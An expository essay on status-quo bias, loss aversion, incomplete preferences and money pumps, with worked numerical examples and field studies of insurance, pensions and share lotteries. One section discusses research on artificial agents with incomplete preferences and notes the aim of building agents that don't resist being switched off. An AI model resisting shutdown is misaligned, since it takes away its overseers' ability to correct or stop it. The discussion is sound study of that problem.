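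Status-quo maintenance seems to violate this principle. Suppose one agent holds A and another holds B−, and each can end up with either. Under the rule, each should keep what it has, so the two should choose differently even though the same outcomes are available to both. A defender could reply that keeping a thing and acquiring it are different outcomes. As with the endowment effect, that reply works only if it is reasonable to give weight to what one already has.

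The argument is also less secure than the one against circular preferences. Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for it and six for the other. One of the extra assumptions is that if two options still cannot be ranked after one is made slightly worse, they also cannot be ranked after some slight worsening of the other.

According to Gustafsson, a person can have complete preferences without having considered every pair of options. She needs only a method for ranking two options when she compares them, just as a calculator has a method for working out any sum without storing every sum. This deals with gaps that exist because she hasn't thought about the matter, but Mandler insists that gaps need not come from complexity or lack of information. The student with the mug knows everything relevant about it, and more thought may not settle whether the full cupboard or the souvenir matters more.

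Keeping what one has can also be defended without assuming that the options cannot be ranked. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that theories on which rationality depends only on a person's own attitudes cannot plausibly condemn status-quo bias. He also discusses the view that it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist. That view may give someone a reason not to replace an old building with a slightly better one. It gives less reason to refuse to trade a mug, because the mug still exists after the trade.

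### Would the agent fill in the gaps itself?

The same dispute appears in a series of online posts about artificial agents. John Wentworth originally defended agents with incomplete preferences in the post *Why Subagents?* He argued that a market of traders, each maximising a utility function, cannot be exploited, even though no single utility function describes the whole market. The market's preferences are incomplete because its behaviour depends on its history. It resembles Mandler's person of several minds, who approves a change only if all her attitudes agree.

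Wentworth later reconsidered. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a group would make agreements that complete its preferences. In the student's case, the souvenir attitude values the mug at $7 and the chocolate at $5, so it vetoes the first trade on the way to A+. The full-cupboard attitude values the mug at $3, so it would veto the second. If both agree in advance to allow both trades, they end with the mug and 50 cents, which each prefers to the mug alone.

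The agreement has to be binding, because the full-cupboard attitude will favor keeping the chocolate once the agent has it. It is also a gamble if the second offer may never come, since the agent would then be left with chocolate, which the souvenir attitude values at $2 less than the mug. Suppose each attitude judges the agreement by its expected value. With an 80 percent chance of the second offer, that value for the souvenir attitude is 0.8 × $7.50 + 0.2 × $5 = $7, the same as keeping the mug. Above 80 percent, both attitudes gain from the agreement. The agent then gives up the mug for chocolate whenever the trader offers that exchange, as if it had a preference between them.

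Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can avoid both losses without completing its preferences. It can remember what it has turned down and never choose anything worse, so after giving up A for B it will refuse A−. Or it can compare whole plans at the start. If A+ is available by way of B, the agent rules out keeping A. It can still end with either B or A+, because it doesn't rank one above the other.

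In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) also tries to do without complete preferences. His rule for choosing among uncertain prospects takes into account every consistent way of filling the gaps in an agent's preferences, and he shows that the rule is immune to a money pump Martin Peterson devised for such agents.

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build artificial agents that don't resist being switched off, and the plan would fail if such agents had reason to fill the gaps. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which an agent with gaps is "invulnerable", meaning that it avoids any series of actions that would foreseeably leave it worse off. This is stricter than being safe from a forced money pump, since an agent that knows A+ is coming and still refuses B is safe from the pump but not invulnerable.

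Gustafsson would object to the memory rule as he does to status-quo maintenance, because it requires the agent to refuse A− on account of an option that is no longer available. Wentworth doubts that a plan made for a known list of offers would be much use in practice, since agents seldom know exactly which trades they will be able to make.

If the agent can estimate the chances, it can treat the first trade as a gamble, as with the two attitudes, and turn it down only if it isn't worth the risk. An agent with no idea what is coming can still avoid A− by remembering A or by keeping what it has, but neither rule will reliably lead it to A+.

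## What does refusing to trade cost the agent?

An agent that keeps its mug, and so never gets the offer of the mug plus 50 cents, ends up worse off than it could have been, although nobody has taken anything from it. For an agent with fixed base values, there is a limit to what one refusal can cost. The agent refuses when the gain G is less than λ × L, where L is the base value of what it would give up. It then misses G − L, which is always less than

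> (λ − 1) × L

With λ at 2 and a holding worth 10, the agent turns down anything worth less than 20, so by refusing it gives up a gain of less than 10. It gives up no more by refusing the same offer fifty times than by refusing it once, whereas it loses more money in every round of a money pump. Without loss aversion, the earlier agent that saw each good as 2.5 times as valuable as the last would pay up to 45 a round until its money ran out.

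But an agent that refuses to trade may not need the protection. If its base values are fixed, nobody can pump it even when λ is 1, so giving losses extra weight only makes it miss good trades. If its valuations are circular, the extra weight can save it from a pump, but then there is no fixed scale for measuring what it misses. A person probably has both kinds of valuation, with a fairly settled view of what a mug is worth to her and a much less settled view of what a lottery ticket is worth.

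### When refusals add up

The limit applies to each refusal separately, so an agent that turns down many different offers can lose much more. Suppose someone offers it a meal for $10 every week, and it values each meal at $19. It refuses because $19 is less than twice $10, so it misses out on $9 each week, or $468 over a year. If Kahneman and colleagues are right that buyers don't treat ordinary spending as a loss, people will buy the meal and avoid this cost.

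A single refusal can also lose the agent a lot if the arrangement lasts. Suppose the agent has a phone contract worth 10 a year and turns down one worth 19 a year at the same price. Over five years it misses out on 45. This is still within the limit, because the contract it would have given up is worth 50 over those years.

The limit doesn't cover later offers that depend on accepting the first one. Suppose each good in a series is worth 1.9 times the one before, and only someone who holds one good can swap it for the next. An agent that judged by base value alone would go from 10 to about 248 in five trades. With λ at 2, the agent refuses the first trade and stays at 10. It forgoes a gain of 9 from that trade and about 229 more from the offers that would have followed. Careers can work this way, since one job often leads to the next, though such a run of bargains is unlikely in a shop.

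### Worse terms without a trade

A seller can profit from the no-trade band even if the agent never trades. In a hypothetical example, an agent's health insurance lets it see a familiar doctor, which is worth 6 a year to it. A rival insurer charges the same premium and offers a convenient clinic instead, also worth 6. With λ at 2, the agent would count switching as a gain of 6 and a loss of 12, so it will switch only if it saves more than 6 on the premium. Its insurer can therefore charge almost 6 a year more than the rival. Without loss aversion, the agent would switch if its insurer charged even a cent more than the rival.

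The insurer does better to raise the premium gradually, because the agent feels a sudden rise as a loss. While the old premium is still the agent's reference point, a rise of r counts as −2 × r and switching counts as 6 − 12 = −6, so the agent leaves if the rise is more than 3. Once the agent is used to paying 3 extra, getting that money back counts only as a gain of 3. Switching then counts as −6 + 3 = −3, so the insurer can raise the premium by another 1.50.

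| Rise | Most the insurer can add | Total above the rival's premium |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Second | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Third | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 5.63 |

The total approaches 6, and the agent pays it every year. This is not a money pump, because the agent accepts no trade and can't keep its old terms. A heavier weight on losses makes a pump harder to run but makes this scheme more profitable. With λ at 3, the insurer could charge almost 12 more than the rival. Competition may return some of the money, since an insurer that expects to overcharge a customer later can afford to offer her a discount to join.

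The scheme works only if the agent would have to give up something it is attached to. If the rival's policy covered the same doctor on the same terms, the agent would save money and lose nothing by switching, so loss aversion would not stop it. When people keep paying more for the same thing, they must have some other reason, such as not having noticed the difference or not wanting to fill in the forms.

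### Where trading stops

Munro and Sugden examine where an agent ends up if it can trade for as long as it likes within a fixed set of bundles, such as all those it could afford at given prices by selling what it has. A reflexive optimum is a bundle that the agent would choose from the whole set when it already holds that bundle, so an agent that reaches one has no wish to trade further.

Under their assumptions, there is always at least one bundle the agent would keep if it held it. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the bundle the agent holds determines the one it would then choose, and a small change in what it holds leads to only a small change in what it chooses.

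To show that trading leads towards a reflexive optimum, Munro and Sugden add two requirements. The agent must make some improving trade whenever it isn't already at an optimum, and its gains must not dwindle to nothing while larger gains are still available. Their proof then goes as follows:

1. Consider every bundle that the agent could still reach through trades it would find acceptable at the time.
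2. After each trade, it can no longer reach some of them. These are bundles it would have accepted before the trade but that are plainly worse than what it now holds. Weak acyclicity prevents it from trading its way down to them.
3. Munro and Sugden measure the gain from a trade by the size of this excluded set. The set of reachable bundles therefore shrinks by at least the gain from each trade.
4. That set can't shrink by a sizeable amount for ever, so the gains must approach zero. By the second requirement, the gains still on offer must approach zero too.

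The agent therefore gets closer and closer to the set of reflexive optima, but it may not settle on any one of them. Munro and Sugden point out that it could drift forever along a circular path that always lies near some optimum, unless its preferences satisfy a stricter condition than weak acyclicity.

If there is only one reflexive optimum, as with Munro and Sugden's smooth formula, the agent's starting point doesn't affect where it ends up. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with equal tastes for coffee pods and tea bags, has 60 pods and 20 tea bags and can trade them one for one. It moves to about 56 and 24, then 52 and 28, then 49 and 31, and eventually comes very close to 40 and 40. Without attachment, it would have gone straight to 40 and 40. So attachment slows the agent down but does it very little other harm if it can keep trading.

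Constant loss aversion can stop the agent much earlier, because of the kink at its current holding. Suppose λ is 2 and the base value of one more pod or tea bag is inversely proportional to how many the agent has. It will swap pods for tea bags one for one only while it has more than twice as many pods as tea bags. If it starts with 60 pods and 20 tea bags, it stops at about 53 and 27, and if the starting amounts are reversed, it stops at about 27 and 53. If it starts anywhere between those two stopping points, it doesn't trade.

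Every bundle in that range is a reflexive optimum, so where the agent ends up depends on where it starts. Having 40 of each would give the highest base value. But the agent loses fairly little by stopping early, because 53 pods and 27 tea bags are worth as much to it as about 38 of each.

Munro and Sugden prove similar results for several people trading with one another. Trading leads towards allocations where, given what each person holds, no further exchange would be acceptable to everyone involved. They call such an allocation a reflexive Pareto optimum and treat it as the natural standard of efficiency. A classroom market could be efficient by this standard even if most of the mugs stayed with the students who happened to receive them, though many trades that would be good by the standard of base values would not have taken place.

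Gaps in preferences can also stop people from making useful exchanges. *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) discusses people who could insure one another but don't. Suppose one farmer earns 100 in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, and her neighbour earns the reverse. If they pooled their incomes, each would have 70 whatever the weather. But both think the chance of a wet year could be anything from 30 to 70 percent. The first farmer would average 82 on her own if the chance were 70 percent, and so would her neighbour if it were 30 percent. Unless they dislike risk strongly, neither can be sure that pooling is better, so both keep what they have.

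Chambers and Melkonyan find that this obstacle depends on people starting with fixed holdings. If farmers can choose how to prepare for the weather, for example by building irrigation, they may have many reasonable plans and strictly prefer none of them to the others. Farmers with identical land and tastes may then choose different plans and later gain by betting with one another.

### Choices that outlast their reasons

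Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested how strongly the current state affects decisions. They asked 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, to make a series of hypothetical decisions without pay. Some students saw all the options described neutrally, while others saw one of the same options described as the current state.

According to a line fitted to all the questions, an option that half the students would choose from a neutral pair would attract about 59 percent as the current state and 41 percent as the alternative. With four equally popular options, the current one would get 38.5 percent and each of the others 20.5 percent. Unpopular options gained the most. One that 9 percent would choose from a neutral set of four could attract about 25 percent as the current state.

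In one question, students imagined being an academic choosing between jobs on the East and West Coasts. When they held neither job, 74 percent chose the East Coast, but only 21 percent did when they already had the West Coast job. Some of this reluctance to switch may be sensible, because moving across a continent is expensive and disruptive.

Another question removed moving costs by having the new landlord pay them. Students acted as head of a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better-located one. Those in the older building said how large a rent increase they would accept to move, and those in the newer building said how large a reduction they would need. As a share of the higher rent, the increase averaged 10.1 percent and the reduction averaged 22.4 percent.

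Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the midpoint, 16.25 percent, as the true value of the better building. The bias towards staying is then 37.8 percent of what the move is worth. A firm in the older building might refuse to move for a 15 percent rent increase even though the newer building is worth more than that to the firm. If λ is the same for money and location, these answers imply that λ is about 1.5.

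A person's earlier choice can also set the current state. In another set of questions, students chose how many aircraft an airline should lease for each of two years, with no cost for changing the fleet. In the clearest version, 87 percent chose a large fleet when the first forecast was good. When the first forecast was bad and the second was good, only 66 percent chose a large fleet for the second year. The other versions gave weaker results, including one with a slight difference in the opposite direction.

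Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions about health insurance at Harvard University. In 1980, 62 percent of employees with a health plan were in the standard Blue Cross plan. Cheaper plans that restricted the choice of doctors then became more popular, mainly among new staff. An earlier study found that only about 3 percent of employees switched plans each year.

| Age | In standard Blue Cross: joined a plan in 1985 or 1986 | In standard Blue Cross: joined before 1980 |
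|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that transfers between plans would have had to be roughly ten times as common for long-standing members' choices to come close to those of new members. But a long-standing member might have had to give up a doctor they had seen for years in order to switch, while a new employee was more likely to be looking for a doctor.

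One exception suggests that many long-standing members were paying attention. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan with a higher deductible (the amount members pay before insurance covers the rest), 466 people switched to it from the standard plan in a single year. Because they could still choose their own doctor, the switch fits attachment to a doctor better than simple neglect, though Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that one familiar alternative is also easier to assess than several new ones.

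Leaving pension choices unchanged looks more like neglect. American university staff could divide their retirement contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds, loans and property, and could change the division every year at no cost. Only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so. Nearly all knew they could, but only about a third thought their original choice had been well informed, and very few could give a reason for leaving it alone.

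It is less clear that this inertia cost them anything, because keeping an old choice does little harm if the person would make it again. New and long-standing members of the same age mostly divided their contributions similarly. The differences were largest among older people. For example, 38 percent of new members aged 60 or over put everything in the bond fund, compared with 33 percent of long-standing members.

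### What inertia costs people with health insurance

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that changed the insurance it offered its staff. He compared two groups of about 1,500 new employees with almost identical demographics, one that joined the year before the premium for comprehensive insurance rose and one that joined the year it rose. The later group was much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance. Many in the earlier group already had it and kept it by default, even though both groups now faced the same prices.

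Handel then used a statistical model to separate inertia from differences in health and attitudes to risk. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), he estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. The figure covers all inertia, so it doesn't separate the effect of attachment to a familiar plan from that of paperwork or inattention. Employees might also have accepted a better plan if someone had offered them one directly.

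Helping individuals choose better could also harm them as a group. Insurance markets suffer from adverse selection, in which people who expect high medical bills are more likely to buy generous cover. This raises the price and drives healthier people away. Inertia slows the process by keeping some healthier people in the generous plan. Handel found that when he reduced inertia in his model, individuals chose better but adverse selection became substantially worse.

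*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* weighs this benefit against the advantage that inertia gives insurers. It studies California's public insurance marketplace, which four companies dominated. People there behaved as if switching plans cost them 44 percent of the average premium. In the model, removing inertia again made adverse selection worse, but it also forced the companies to compete harder. Average premiums fell by 13.2 percent, and people were better off by $902 a year on average.

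Inertia raised premiums by about 15 percent. The increase was much smaller than the 44 percent that existing customers might have tolerated, because an insurer that raises its price for everyone becomes less attractive to new customers. The gains from removing inertia were much smaller when the researchers assumed either that insurers had no market power or that no payments between insurers offset differences in their customers' health.

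These results support the idea that sellers gain when customers are slow to leave, but they don't show that loss aversion keeps them there. A customer who never compares plans is just as profitable as one who compares them and can't bear to lose her doctor. The two need different help, though, because a reminder might be enough for the first, while the second already knows what else is available.

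### Shares won in a lottery

Investors who trade often are unlikely to be just inattentive. In *Endowment Effects in the Field*, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017) studied 1.5 million people in India who applied for shares in initial public offerings. Lotteries decided who received shares, so winners and losers should have had similar tastes and beliefs. Once trading began, winners could sell their shares and losers could buy shares on the market, so if ownership made no difference, the two groups should soon have been about equally likely to hold them.

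Winners were still significantly more likely than losers to hold the shares after one month, six months and two years. The difference also appeared among highly active investors, and Anagol and colleagues conclude that inertia alone can't explain it. The effect was smaller among people with more experience of such share sales, which fits List's findings about experienced collectors.

Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold for resale. Most investors presumably buy shares to sell them eventually, so these results suggest that the effect extends further than Kahneman and colleagues expected.

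But the effect may not cost the investors much. If the market price of a share is about right, neither keeping it nor going without it is a bad deal on average. The owner mainly bears the extra risk of having more of her money in one company than she would have chosen. With the health plans, by contrast, people could stay in a worse option for years while a better one was available.

### Offers from people who know more

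Refusing a trade that looks good can be sensible when the other person knows more about the goods. Suppose someone inherits a painting that is equally likely to be a copy worth $100 or an original worth $900, so she values it at $500. A dealer who can tell the difference offers $550, which he would do only for an original. If she overlooks this and sells, she loses $350. If λ is 2, she will ask for at least $1,000 and keep the painting. But she will also turn down $950 from a neighbour who knows no more than she does and just likes the picture.

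People often fail to consider why someone is willing to trade with them. A similar mistake in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. One evolutionary defence of the endowment effect is that it offsets people's failure to consider the other trader's reasons.

Suppose people swap used bicycles, and only the owner knows how good each one is. The bicycles' values are spread evenly from 4 to 12, averaging 8. Other owners keep any bicycle worth more than 8, so those on offer are worth only 6 on average. An agent that overlooks this expects to receive 8. If it also has a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.33, the two errors cancel out, because it trades away only bicycles worth less than 8/1.33, or about 6, as it would if it made neither error.

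| Agent | Expects to receive | λ | Swaps if its own bicycle is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes neither error | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Only overlooks why others trade | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Only has an endowment effect | 6 | 1.33 | 4.5 |
| Makes both errors | 8 | 1.33 | 6 |

The agent that makes both errors swaps in the same cases as the agent that makes neither, but it would do worse if it corrected only one. If it lost only the endowment effect, it would give up bicycles worth between 6 and 8 for ones worth 6 on average. If it understood why others trade but kept the endowment effect, it would miss good swaps whenever its own bicycle was worth between 4.5 and 6. Both errors can therefore persist if people inherit or copy one trait at a time, because losing only one is a disadvantage.

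The offset is exact only when λ equals what the agent expects to receive divided by what it receives on average. With λ at 2, the agent would swap only a bicycle worth less than 4, and there are none, so it would miss every good swap. A λ of 2 would be right if goods on offer were usually half as good as people expected. No single λ can suit every market, and for new mugs in a shop, whose quality is not hidden, a λ above 1 only prevents good swaps.

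Plott and Zeiler's swap experiment fits this account, since people who knew they had received their item at random had less reason to distrust the one offered in exchange. But the other changes to the procedure may have mattered more.

Suspicion of offers doesn't protect a customer from the company she already buys from. Her insurer can raise her premium without persuading her to accept a trade. If she also suspects that rival policies have hidden faults, the insurer can raise the premium further before she leaves.
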